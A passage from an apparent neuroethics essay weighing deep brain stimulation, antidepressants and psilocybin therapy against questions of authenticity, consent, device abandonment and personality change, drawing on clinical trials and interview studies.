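It is uncertain how often the unwanted psychological effects persist. Torres Díaz, Ayerbe Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, conclude that changes in mood and behaviour after psychiatric DBS are mostly temporary and that clinicians can reverse them by adjusting the stimulation. They find no robust data showing that such changes last. But they also say that adjustment can reverse manic episodes only "in some cases", and with so few long-term studies, researchers could easily miss a lasting effect.

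Other treatments are harder to suspend. Meier and D'Sa note that the half-lives of psychoactive drugs range from a few hours to several weeks, and a drug needs about five half-lives to leave the body almost completely. Methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, is gone within a day or so, whereas a drug with a half-life of a week takes more than a month. A psychedelic also wears off within a day, but therapists cannot undo the experience, and they hope its effects will last.

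| Treatment | How soon the direct effect can stop | What may remain | Can doctors compare the patient with and without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Minutes to hours | Scar tissue, some rewiring, memories | Usually |
| Short-acting drug | Hours to a day | Some adaptation of the brain, withdrawal symptoms | Often |
| Long-acting drug | Weeks or longer | The same | Rarely in time for a decision |
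| Lesion surgery | Never | The destroyed tissue and most of its effects | Only with records from before |
| Single psychedelic dose | Hours, without any further action | The experience and any change of outlook | Only with records from before |

### Two effects on a decision

Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors routinely use this feature of DBS when a patient with a stimulator has to make a medical decision, including one that has nothing to do with the brain. They distinguish two ways a stimulator can affect a decision.

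A threshold effect changes whether the patient has decision-making capacity. Meier and D'Sa imagine a patient, Margaret, whose epilepsy responds to DBS. With the stimulator off, she has seizures that make it hard for her to retain and weigh information, so she needs it on to make decisions, whereas the Dutch patient needed it off. Meier and D'Sa argue that if a patient with a stimulator seems to lack capacity, doctors should try the opposite setting, on or off, at least once before deciding for her. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* already requires all practicable steps to help someone decide for herself, and switching the stimulator on or off is often practicable.

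A supra-threshold effect changes which option a patient chooses, even though she has capacity throughout. For example, another Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. Surgeons can give her a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties, which would make her life more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. Or they can attempt a harder operation to remove the cancer, which might prolong her life. The stimulation that helps her move also lowers her mood. With the device on, she fully understands both options but finds the risks and long recovery of the bigger operation unacceptable. With the device off, she feels able to manage that operation.

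A doctor who saw Ruth only once would record a valid decision and never learn that she might have made the opposite one. Meier and D'Sa call such a difference in capacity or choice an on/off discrepancy. To find it, they would offer every patient with a stimulator a second consultation with the device in the other state. This consultation must be optional, because a patient with capacity may refuse to change her settings and still make the decision, and having a stimulator is no reason to doubt her capacity.

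The check is less conclusive than it looks. If Ruth's two answers differ, she may simply have changed her mind, as people without implants also do about cancer surgery, and she has had longer to think by the second consultation. She can also tell that the device is off, because her stiffness or tremor returns. If her answer followed the switch back and forth several times, a change of mind would be a poor explanation, but few surgical teams could spare the time to test this. Matching answers are not conclusive either. Meier and D'Sa would then treat her preference as unaffected by the stimulation, but if years of stimulation had permanently altered her attitude to risk, that change would be present whether the device was on or off.

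### Five ways to settle a discrepancy

Suppose Ruth's device is normally on, and she turned down the bigger operation at the first consultation but wanted it at the second, when the device was off. Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to proceed.

1. **Follow the choice she makes in her usual state.** Ruth would get the stoma. She thinks about her options in this state between appointments, and will probably live with the result in it. But her neurologist might have to reduce the current next year, and she could then wish she had chosen differently. The rule also lets a side effect decide how long she may live merely because it is there most of the time.

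2. **Follow her latest choice.** Ruth would get the bigger operation. This is close to ordinary practice, and gives her the most time to reflect and gather information. But she may have spent only a few hours with the device off, so the choice may not last. The rule works especially badly for patients whose settings change often.

3. **Follow her earliest choice.** Ruth would get the stoma, on the basis of the least information and the least thought. It would also need a new legal mechanism, because a patient who has capacity today isn't bound by what she decided last week. And it is a matter of chance which state she was in when somebody first asked. If the surgeons had first seen her with the device off, this rule and the previous one would have swapped results.

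4. **Confront her with her reasons from the other state.** The doctors write down her reasons word for word, change the state, wait for the effects to settle and ask again. Only then do they show her the first set of reasons and ask whether she wants to reconsider. To be fair to both states, they would have to switch the device once more and show her the second set. This would teach everyone the most, but it takes a great deal of time and Ruth might still give two answers.

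5. **Redesign the options until she chooses the same one in both states.** The surgeons might add treatment for her mood and more help at home to the offer of the bigger operation. If she then accepts it with the device on and off, nobody has to decide which Ruth to believe. Medicine doesn't always allow such changes, though, and doctors who keep removing the options she disagrees with herself about could end up offering her only one.

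Meier and D'Sa don't recommend one strategy for every case, because they think that would mean taking sides on what authenticity is. Ruth's case allows more specific advice, because her low mood is an unwanted side effect and may be making the recovery look worse than it is likely to be. The doctors could start with the fourth strategy and ask her, in each state, to describe the months after surgery. If her description with the device on is much bleaker than anything the surgeons have told her, they have a reason to put less trust in the choice she makes with it on, whichever state is her usual one. Her neurologist could also look for a setting that is easier on her mood, if the cancer allows the delay.

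### Why neither state is neutral

The off state has its own influences on a patient, so switching the device off may not reveal what he really wants. A Parkinson's patient without stimulation has more symptoms, is usually still taking dopamine drugs, and remembers life with the current on. Switching off DBS for depression may bring back the despair that led the patient to surgery. Meier and D'Sa accept that their check suits such patients less well, since it could cause extreme distress or put someone in danger.

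The patient can't compare the two states from a neutral one, because she is either under stimulation or not whenever she reads the reasons she recorded. She often can't tell which part of her thinking the current has influenced, because all of it feels like her own. Meier and D'Sa consider asking a clinician to judge which choice fits her life story better, but few clinicians know a patient well enough. Asking a relative would bring new influences into the decision, and a patient who has capacity must agree to it.

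Even without a neutral state, doctors can answer more limited questions, such as in which state the patient remembers more, takes both good and bad outcomes seriously, or responds to an objection. In Graham's case, switching the stimulator off might show that his boldness depends on the current, but not that the cautious man who reappeared was the authentic one.

### Who controls the switch

Pugh's argument from autonomy depends on patients having some control over their stimulation. In practice, the clinician sets limits and the patient can adjust the stimulation within them using a handset. Starke, Akmazoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, reviewed 36 interview studies, 26 of them about DBS, and found that autonomy was a central theme in 20. One of the studies, by Mosley and colleagues, is titled "Woe betides anybody who tries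 to turn me down". A patient who feels that way has control over his stimulation but won't use it to find out what he thinks at a lower setting.

Adaptive, or closed-loop, DBS gives the device part of the control. The manufacturer Medtronic (2025) announced European approval of its adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in January 2025. US approval followed in February, and Medtronic called it the largest commercial launch of brain-computer interface technology ever. Patients in Japan had been able to use the system since 2020.

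The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) explains how the system works. The implant measures the combined electrical activity of cells around the electrode, at frequencies where this activity tends to strengthen when a patient becomes slow and stiff. In one of its two modes, the device raises the current when this signal goes above an upper threshold, lowers it when the signal falls below a lower threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The other mode uses a single threshold and reacts faster. In both modes, the clinician sets the highest and lowest current.

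When a patient pauses the adaptive mode, the stimulation returns to a fixed level, so pausing cannot show her how she feels without stimulation. The manufacturer built the adaptive mode into earlier implants but left it disabled. According to Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson's aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals*, clinicians can now switch it on wirelessly in more than 40,000 people. These people agreed to surgery for stimulation that only a person could adjust, so their doctors should ask for consent again, even though the change needs no new operation.

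The main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 85 patients who were already doing well on ordinary DBS, and 60 went on to the test periods at home. They kept diaries of their good hours, meaning hours when they could move well without troublesome involuntary movements. A patient counted as a success if they lost less than two good hours a day on adaptive stimulation. By this undemanding standard, 91 per cent succeeded in the two-threshold mode and 79 per cent in the single-threshold mode. Including patients who tried a mode and found it unacceptable lowers the rates to 79 and 64 per cent. The FDA had found a statistical flaw in the original definition of success, and the definition was changed after the fact, so the trial could not formally test its main result. On average, patients gained 1.3 good hours a day in the two-threshold mode and 0.6 in the single-threshold mode.

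Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, report that about 45 per cent of the patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer good hours with it. They suggest that it may have felt steadier or given patients more confidence. Expectation may also have influenced the preference, since everyone knew when they had moved to the new system. The same problem affects *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), a study of eight patients. Their overall well-being improved with adaptive stimulation, and six chose to keep it.

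These studies provide little evidence about personality. The FDA lists one case of apathy and one of depressed mood that the ADAPT-PD investigators linked to stimulation after the switch to adaptive mode. That is reassuring, but the trial excluded people with marked depression, and its listed outcomes don't include a personality questionnaire. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, the signal that controls the current has only a weak and inconsistent relationship with mood, so a device could keep a patient's movement well controlled while her mood rose and fell with the current. If Graham had such a device, his appetite for risk might vary over a single day, and "on" would no longer be a single state to compare with "off". His neurologist would have to fix the current at a known level before asking him anything important.

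Automatic control can also go wrong. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) describes a patient whose brain signal drifted over 60 days, for unknown reasons, until the thresholds no longer suited it and the device set the current badly. Clinicians in the eight-patient study needed seven sessions on average to get the settings right.

### When the device stops and nobody will fix it

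A patient can also lose control more simply, when a battery runs down or a lead breaks. Her treatment can continue only while someone supplies the parts and expertise. If his device failed permanently, Adrian, the Johnny Cash listener, would probably lose both the relief from his compulsions and the self he believed DBS had given him.

People who receive an implant in a trial are especially at risk of being left without funding for later care. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (2024) explains how this happens in the United States. An ethics board may approve a trial that has no plan for care afterwards, the funder may be unwilling to pay, and the researchers may not reach an agreement with the manufacturer. Insurers can then refuse to cover maintenance as not "medically necessary", even for someone whose depression lifted after every other treatment had failed.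 In one case cited in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (2025), patients had to have their implants removed because the trial lacked money, and some were ready to take out second mortgages to keep them. Participants whose device doesn't help may have to pay for its removal.

Approved devices are not entirely safe from this. Six of the physicians (46 per cent) interviewed for *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice* (2026) reported problems after companies lost staff, closed or ended support for a product. Some patients had implants that no longer worked and that nobody would repair.

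People disagree about how much blame this deserves. A developer quoted in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* (2024) described the shock and loss of a paralysed person who had trained for a long time to use a brain-controlled exoskeleton and had to give it up when the trial ended. Another developer called the lack of later access a grey area, because researchers repeatedly tell participants that they may not benefit. That warning covers the risk that a device won't work, but it does much less to prepare participants for losing one that works and has changed their lives. They may be unable to imagine that loss when they sign the consent form.

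A group convened by the neurologist Michael Okun has tried to define abandonment, after finding only seven relevant articles among 734. Its definition, reported in *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2025), covers failing to give patients the basic information they need for consent, failing to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support during the device's labelled lifetime, and neglecting urgent problems that make the device unsafe or ineffective. Whether the end of a trial counts as abandonment depends on the circumstances, so trial participants, who are the most exposed patients, have the least definite protection.

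*Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (2026) is stricter. It recommends that no trial begin without enough money for participants to leave and have the implant removed, or to refuse removal and keep it. It also recommends plans for spare parts and repairs if the sponsor goes bankrupt. Research ethics committees could require all this before approving a trial. But in the DBS trials examined in *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* (2025), Dutch committees barely discussed it, because they regarded DBS as standard care that patients would continue to receive. That assumption is reasonable where the health system pays for the treatment, but not for an American with an experimental implant for depression.

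## Antidepressants and the medicated self

A psychiatrist can withdraw an antidepressant over some weeks and ask the patient what has changed. Peter Kramer did this with the first patient he treated with Prozac, a woman he calls Tess. Prozac is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), one of a class of drugs that make more of the neurotransmitter serotonin available to brain cells. Kramer's portrait of Tess, reprinted in *Excerpts from Must Read Books & Articles on Mental Health Topics*, describes an engaging survivor whose private life had gone badly. She thought men found her unattractive, and she had spent four years attached to a married man who came and went as he pleased and finally chose his wife.

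A profile of Peter Kramer in the Los Angeles Times (1993) reports that his patient Tess loved the changes Prozac made. After he weaned her off it, she demanded it back, pleading, "I am not myself." Another of his patients called himself "better than well". In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), Kramer tried to explain why patients on the drug felt more like the people they had always imagined themselves to be. He also coined the term "cosmetic psychopharmacology", which Creative Nonfiction's *Peter D. Kramer* defines as using medication to tweak personality traits.

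Tess is a harder case for the self-discovery view than Graham, the surveyor whom DBS made bold. Graham's sister remembered him as a daring boy, but Tess had been the person she called her real self only briefly, while on medication. She could reply that depression had hidden that person for most of her life. On Frankfurt's view, she doesn't need this reply, because she endorses the change without reservation.

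Kramer's critics doubt that such transformations are common. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *How Anecdotes Sell Drugs* rejects the claims that Prozac was extraordinarily effective and that it could make people better than well. A few striking cases can't show how often the drug has this effect. But if it had this effect even on Tess alone, the question remains whether she was right about which self was hers.

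### Contentment without a reason

In 2002 the bioethicist Carl Elliott spoke about antidepressants to the President's Council on Bioethics, a committee advising the American president. According to the transcript, *Happiness and Sadness* (2002), the chairman had asked him to cover "SSRIs and our souls". Elliott's best-known example, from his essays of the period, is an accountant in a comfortable suburb who looks at his house and his lawnmower one day and wonders whether this is all there is. An antidepressant might make him feel better, but Elliott thinks the man may have noticed something true about his life. If so, his unhappiness is a fitting response, and the drug would quiet it without changing his life.

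The President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003) develops a similar worry in its chapter "Happy Souls", which includes sections titled "Living Truly" and "What Sorrow Teaches, What Discontent Provokes". The Council feared that a drug could supply happy feelings without the loves and achievements that ought to produce them, so that people could no longer judge from their moods how their lives were going. Lawler (2004) says the Council's main fear in the chapter is that "some kind of super-Prozac" might rob us of our distinctive humanity.

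DeGrazia does not object in principle to people remaking themselves with drugs if they do it honestly and autonomously, so he could accept the accountant's new contentment as authentic. Elliott can answer that the tablets may remove the dissatisfaction the accountant would need to judge the result, much as stimulation may have removed the fear that would have made Graham hesitate.

That suspicion is reasonable about a man who is merely bored, but weaker for someone who is clinically depressed, because depression makes decent lives look worthless and drains the energy a person needs to leave a bad one. Treatment might have helped Tess put up with the married man, or it might have given her the confidence to stop seeing him. A doctor can't know in advance which effect treatment will have, but can ask a few months later whether the patient still sees what was wrong with her situation and whether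 she has done anything about it.

In a 2005 essay, the ethicist Erik Parens explains why the two sides so often talk past each other. People who start from gratitude think we should mostly accept our nature as given and be slow to alter it, while people who start from creativity think our main responsibility is to transform ourselves. Both care about authenticity, so one side can object that a drug separates Tess from who she is, and the other can praise it for letting her become who she is. Parens thinks most of us are drawn to both views and shouldn't expect to settle permanently in either. His account describes the disagreement well, but it doesn't help Tess's psychiatrist decide whether to renew her prescription.

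### Did the drug change the patients or only their mood?

Both sides assume that antidepressants can change more than mood, but this is not obvious. Depressed people tend to describe themselves as anxious, touchy and withdrawn. When the depression lifts, they may describe themselves more favorably on a personality questionnaire without having changed in any lasting way. Psychologists call this the state effect hypothesis. If it is correct, a woman like Ruth, who woke without dread six weeks after starting antidepressants, has returned to her old temperament; otherwise, the drug may have given her one she never had.

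Tony Tang and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009). They randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to the SSRI paroxetine (120 patients), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60). The patients filled in a questionnaire that covers neuroticism (emotional instability) and extraversion (which includes cheerfulness as well as sociability). Clinicians rated their depression separately.

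After eight weeks, the placebo patients' depression had fallen by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism had fallen by only 0.18 and their extraversion had hardly changed. This counts against the state effect hypothesis, which implies that such a large improvement in mood should have improved their personality scores too.

To compare the drug with the placebo fairly, Tang's team had to allow for the fact that patients on paroxetine improved more. They paired each placebo patient with a paroxetine patient whose depression had improved by the same amount. Suppose a man on placebo dropped 12 points on the depression scale. They would compare him with someone on paroxetine who had also dropped 12 points, so that a difference between the two in neuroticism couldn't be due to a difference in recovery. In these pairs, the paroxetine patients reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism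 and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. (The Carlat Report's *Can SSRIs Change Personality*, a summary for psychiatrists, gives these two figures the wrong way round.)

The ratios sound more precise than they are. Neuroticism fell so little in the placebo patients that a drop twice as large would still have been small, but it would have halved the first ratio. Pairing people by how much they improved also loses some of the protection of randomisation, because people who recover on a placebo may differ from those who recover on a drug. Another comparison in the trial doesn't depend on pairing. NIMH's *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness* reports that when some placebo patients chose to take paroxetine after the eight weeks, their personality scores changed much more than they had on placebo. But these patients knew they were now getting the drug.

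A subtler objection is that most items on the depression scale cover bodily symptoms, such as poor sleep and appetite, whereas the neuroticism questionnaire has none. Two patients could therefore improve by 12 points on this scale, one by sleeping and eating better and the other by worrying less, and only the second would look less neurotic. Schalet, Tang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data to test this in *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*. As the objection predicts, paroxetine beat placebo only on psychological symptoms. But when they controlled for those symptoms alone, the drug's effect on neuroticism shrank but remained. This answers the objection fairly well, though it isn't a replication, because many of the same researchers were studying the same patients.

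Trials in people who aren't depressed have been less favourable, and they provide poor support for cosmetic psychopharmacology. If an SSRI acts directly on temperament, it might also do so in these people, and Tang told Science News in 2009 that confirmation of his findings would raise the controversial possibility of using the drugs that way. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave 80 healthy relatives of depressed patients either the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo for four weeks. Neither neuroticism nor extraversion differed significantly between the groups on either of two questionnaires. Agreeableness rose slightly on the drug, but the difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of traits they had tested. However, the trial was short, the dose was modest, and the participants' neuroticism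 was already low. Knorr and colleagues also describe two earlier, smaller trials that did find changes in healthy volunteers, such as more sociable behaviour on paroxetine.

Expectation may explain part of the change in depressed patients. In a trial that compared escitalopram with psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, 29 patients took escitalopram for six weeks and also received psychological support. Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023) report in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* that these patients' neuroticism fell by 0.38 of a point on a five-point scale. Before treatment, each patient had rated from 0 to 100 how much they expected escitalopram to help. Each extra point on this rating went with a further fall of about 0.01, so a patient who rated it 50 points higher than another would typically show an extra drop of half a point, more than the average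 effect. In the researchers' statistical model, a patient who expected no benefit would have shown no significant change, but this is an extrapolation because no such patient took part. Tang's placebo group should have controlled for expectation, unless patients could tell from side effects which pill they were taking, which Weiss and colleagues note often happens with SSRIs.

*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* is a 2017 meta-analysis of 207 studies, most of them of clinical treatment. It found that emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, changed most, and that the kind of treatment made little difference. Brent Roberts, who led the work, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that after about three months of treatment, people had gained about half as much stability as they would over their whole adult lives. Many of the studies had no control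 group, but the evidence that many kinds of treatment make people less neurotic is still much stronger than the evidence that SSRIs do so through a mechanism of their own, which comes mainly from one trial.

This helps DeGrazia's side in one way. Few people think that cognitive therapy makes its patients inauthentic, and Tang's therapy patients became more extraverted than the placebo group even after allowing for their recovery. If the resulting trait is the same, the objection to the drug has to be about how it works. A therapist offers reasons the patient can reject, while paroxetine offers none. On the coherence view, this difference matters less if the patient already wanted to worry less.

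The trial also blurs the line between treatment and cosmetic use. Among patients who did well on paroxetine, those whose neuroticism fell most were the least likely to relapse. Penn Today quotes one of the researchers, Robert DeRubeis, suggesting that SSRIs might be seen as "personality-normalizing agents". The maker of paroxetine helped to fund the work, and calling the change "normalizing" assumes that high neuroticism is a fault. But if a calmer temperament protects Ruth from another winter of depression, her doctor has a medical reason to want the change, whatever it does for her social life. The trial did not measure whether paroxetine changed what patients thought important.

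### Emotional blunting

Some patients taking antidepressants complain that they feel little happiness or sadness even when they have reason to. Psychiatrists call this emotional blunting. It is close to the reverse of what the Council feared, which was drugs that would make people happy for no reason. The standard measure is the Oxford Questionnaire on the Emotional Side-effects of Antidepressants, on which patients rate such things as feeling detached, enjoying less and having duller emotions.

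*Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) reports that most estimates of how many patients experience blunting range from about 40 per cent to over 60 per cent. One survey of 1,829 users found it in about 60 per cent, and a later international survey of 953 found it in 71 per cent. The true figures may well be lower, because people who feel numb have more reason to answer a survey about side effects, and respondents must remember how they felt before. Most of the studies also assessed patients at only one point in time, so they can't show whether the tablets or remaining depression caused the numbness.

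Clinicians have some ways to tell emotional blunting from lingering depression. A patient who is still depressed usually feels low, whereas a patient with blunting may have lost her bad feelings along with her good ones. Blunting often begins after the patient starts the drug or raises the dose, and it may ease when the dose is lowered. A doctor who mistakes blunting for depression may raise the dose and make the blunting worse.

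Experiments on healthy people avoid confusing the drug's effects with lingering symptoms of depression. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, 66 volunteers took escitalopram or placebo for at least three weeks, and those on the drug responded less to reward and punishment in learning tasks. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* also found that volunteers on the drug learned less from punishment. Responding less to feedback in a laboratory task is not the same as emotional numbness in daily life, but it makes it more plausible that the drug affects emotion.

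Even with a correct figure, we wouldn't know how many patients are worse off. In a large survey that De las Cuevas describes, nearly half reported blunting. Many found it distressing, but a substantial minority were indifferent or thought it did them good. The same person may also change her mind. During an episode, when every feeling is painful, it is a relief to feel less. Two years later, when the pain has gone and she takes the tablets only to prevent its return, she may notice that they dull other feelings too. De las Cuevas argues that doctors can't classify blunting as a benefit or a harm without knowing the stage of the illness and what the patient wants from treatment.

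*What helps and what hinders antidepressant discontinuation?* (Meißner, Meyrose and Nestoriuc, 2024) reports interviews with 32 recovered patients, most of whom thought their antidepressants had worked. One, a 39-year-old woman, used to cry easily and had "completely lost that" on medication. She had also had surgery for a tumour, and was afraid that she would not cope without the drug if a check-up brought bad news. Another patient hoped "to be me again".

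People who have stopped taking antidepressants sometimes describe what they lost through emotional flatness. In *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice* (2026), a single father said that being able to control any emotion had been "great", but that he wanted his daughter to learn about emotions from him. He was one of only eight people out of 31 who had managed to stop by the time of the interview, so his experience may not be typical.

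Such accounts support Elliott up to a point. Suppose Ruth is still taking her tablets three years on when her oldest friend dies, and she sits through the funeral composed and almost bored. Grief would have been fitting, and the drug may have dulled it. But she can still judge that the friendship mattered, and be troubled that she feels so little. Hannah, interviewed for *I want to live life, not just be in it!* (2025), a study of people cutting down psychiatric drugs, described having no feelings for her children or partner while medicated: "But I knew that I loved them." She had kept her values after losing the feelings that normally go with them, so she could use those values to object to the treatment.

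That makes blunting easier to deal with than Graham's boldness. Ruth's doctor can ask what she misses, then suggest a lower dose, a different drug or a planned withdrawal, and Ruth can weigh the risk of relapse by standards she has always held. It is harder when a patient is too blunted to mind, like the DBS patient who didn't care about his own apathy. De las Cuevas recommends asking every patient neutral questions about blunting during follow-up instead of waiting for complaints. A relative may also have noticed that the patient no longer laughs or cries.

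### Effects that patients say outlast the drug

This advice assumes that the feelings return when the drug stops, but some people say that theirs did not. For *It’s taken away the most fundamental things about being human*, Brugi, Budd and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people in the United Kingdom whose sexual side effects had lasted at least three months after they stopped an SSRI or a similar drug. All ten described genital numbness, a loss of interest in sex or both, and many also described emotional numbness. Most had lived with the condition for five years or more.

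A man the researchers call Tony compared his experiences to eating chocolate with a bad cold. Arthur said he had been happy in a new relationship and then, almost overnight, felt nothing for his partner. Thomas said he was "having to remember who I was" to keep being that person. Michael had been unsure of his sexual orientation before he took the drug and felt he had lost the way to find out.

Brugi and colleagues recruited participants through an association for people with the condition, and the participants had diagnosed themselves, so the interviews can't show how common it is or prove that the drugs caused it. Depression itself can also reduce sexual desire. One analysis of medical records put the rate at 1 in 216 people prescribed these drugs, while a systematic review concluded that existing research doesn't allow a reliable estimate. Patients may be too embarrassed to report the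 problem, and several of the ten participants said that doctors had dismissed them when they did. But people who develop sexual difficulties years later for another reason may blame a drug they once took. The accounts are consistent enough to justify long-term studies.

If the drugs are responsible, these patients fare badly under every account of authenticity. They don't endorse the change, it fits nothing they valued before, and they remember a self they would prefer but can't get back by stopping treatment. The argument for self-creation doesn't help them either, because it defends changes that people choose. Frank, another of the ten, said he would never have taken the tablets if he had known there was any chance of this. Lucas blamed himself because he had pressed his doctor for the prescription without looking up the drug first.

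A doctor can tell patients in a minute or two that some people report lasting sexual and emotional numbness, and that nobody knows how often it happens or can promise that it will pass. A patient with mild symptoms might then try psychotherapy first, while one who can't get out of bed or is thinking of suicide might reasonably take the tablets anyway.

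## Psychedelic therapy and lasting changes in belief and value

Psychedelic therapy usually involves one or two doses, and the patient has to decide whether to take the first before she knows what it is like. With a daily antidepressant, she can reconsider the treatment each time she takes a tablet.

Suppose Nadia, a 48-year-old chemistry teacher, has been depressed for three years, and two antidepressants haven't helped. She is an atheist who thinks the mind is simply what the brain does. Above all, she wants to be well enough to teach again. Her psychiatrist tells her about a trial of psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms.

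### From a capsule to a belief

Treatment starts with preparation, when Nadia's therapists get to know her, describe what might happen and advise her not to fight it, because resistance tends to make the experience worse. On the day of the dose, she swallows the capsules and lies down, often with eyeshades and music, and a therapist stays with her until the effects fade. In later sessions, called integration, she and her therapists discuss her experience and what she might do about it. Research trials can involve less support. In the trial described in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026), healthy volunteers had one group session the day before, a chaperone on the day, and a discussion five or six hours after the dose.

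The body converts psilocybin into psilocin, which activates serotonin 2A receptors in the brain. Under a model called REBUS (short for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"), the brain normally relies on its established beliefs to interpret events. For example, Nadia believes she is a failure, so when a former pupil thanks her, she assumes he is being polite. In this model, the drug lowers the brain's confidence in such beliefs, so contrary experiences are more likely to change them. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues caution that researchers still need to connect this idea to brain activity recorded while people are on psilocybin.

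The experience can be overwhelming. Some people feel the boundary between themselves and the world dissolve, or feel that everything is one. Many also feel strongly that they have learned something directly, without the evidence they would normally want. Psychedelics also make people more suggestible, and Villiger (2024) notes in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* that this may continue for some time after the session. Nadia might therefore come away certain that she has discovered something, even though her account of it came partly from the people around her.

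### Do people give up materialism?

*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who were already planning to take a psychedelic at a retreat or ceremony. They rated statements about questions such as whether the mind is purely physical or whether other realms exist, a week beforehand and again four weeks and six months afterward. The survey drew 866 people, but the comparisons over time cover only 122. On average, these people moved away from materialism, the view that everything is physical. The effect size was 0.33 at four weeks and 0.46 at six months, which is small to moderate. Among the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic before, it was 0.73 at six months.

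People who book a retreat may already be drawn to such ideas, and those who were most impressed may have been most likely to keep answering surveys. The survey also had no comparison group. The shift was, if anything, larger at six months than at four weeks, long after the drug had left the body, which suggests that later reading and conversation played a part. Belief in fate also rose at first, but the rise didn't last across the whole group. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that psychedelic culture reinforces this belief less.

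Thirty-seven per cent of those who began as firm dualists, believing that mind and matter are separate, moved to a milder or mixed view. But people who had been neutral about panpsychism, the view that mind is present in all things, tended to become believers. This second shift doesn't quite fit the REBUS model, which might lead one to expect people to become less certain of everything.

Timmermann and colleagues also put some of their questions to the depressed patients in the trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram. Over six weeks, the 30 psilocybin patients moved away from materialism and the 29 escitalopram patients did not. This is better evidence because patients were randomly assigned to treatment. But the difference between the groups was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.041) and would not have been on a two-sided test. Most patients could probably also tell whether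 they had received a full dose of psilocybin or the 1 mg given to the escitalopram group.

Retrospective surveys report larger changes. Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, surveyed 1,606 people who said that a psychedelic had changed their beliefs. The share who attributed consciousness to insects rose from 33 per cent before the experience to 57 per cent after, and the share who attributed it to non-human primates rose from 63 to 83 per cent. *Navigating groundlessness*, a 2025 interview study, cites another retrospective survey, in which half of those who were atheists before taking the psychedelic DMT said they no longer were. Nayak and Griffiths did not survey people whose beliefs had stayed the same, so their figures show what sort of beliefs can change but not how often they do. The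 figures also depend on respondents' memories of what they used to believe.

*On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, a 2024 commentary, reports that Nayak's team found little or no change in metaphysical beliefs when they instead followed people forward in time. Religiousness also seems to change little. Twelve weeks after the dose, Kerr-Gaffney's volunteers reported a greater increase in spirituality on psilocybin than on placebo, but no greater increase in religiousness. If Nadia changes, she is probably more likely to start saying that everything is connected than to become religious.

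### Traits and values in controlled trials

In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported that healthy volunteers became more open after psilocybin, meaning more curious and more responsive to art and to their own feelings. Jerotic (2025) notes in *Is there room for ethics of authenticity in psilocybin research?* that this group's early studies found no reliable change in neuroticism.

Studies of depressed patients have found personality changes after psilocybin therapy. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* (Erritzoe, Roseman and colleagues, 2018) reports on 20 patients with treatment-resistant depression who received two doses. Three months later they were less neurotic and more extraverted, but the study had no control group. In the trial comparing psilocybin with escitalopram, neuroticism fell by 0.63 of a point with psilocybin, more than with escitalopram, according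 to *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*, a 2026 review. As with antidepressants, recovery from depression may account for part of the change.

Recovery from depression can't explain personality change in healthy volunteers, but placebo-controlled studies disagree about whether such change occurs. Jerotic discusses a 2024 study by Godfrey and colleagues, who found lower neuroticism and higher agreeableness after a single dose. The fall in neuroticism depended partly on how meaningful the experience was and how much people dreaded losing their sense of self. Kerr-Gaffney's team gave 89 volunteers 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg of psilocybin, or a starch placebo, and found no difference from placebo on any of the five main personality traits after one week or twelve weeks. Their trial was small and could have missed a modest effect, and more than a third of the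 volunteers had taken psilocybin before.

*Personality changes following first-time psychedelic use in college students in Germany* (Volkmann, Seitz and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 students who tried a psychedelic for the first time, outside the laboratory, and 1,066 who never had. Over a year, the first-time users became slightly more open and slightly less conscientious than the others. The differences shrank when the researchers controlled for factors such as psychiatric diagnoses and other drug use. The first-time users may also have been changing already.

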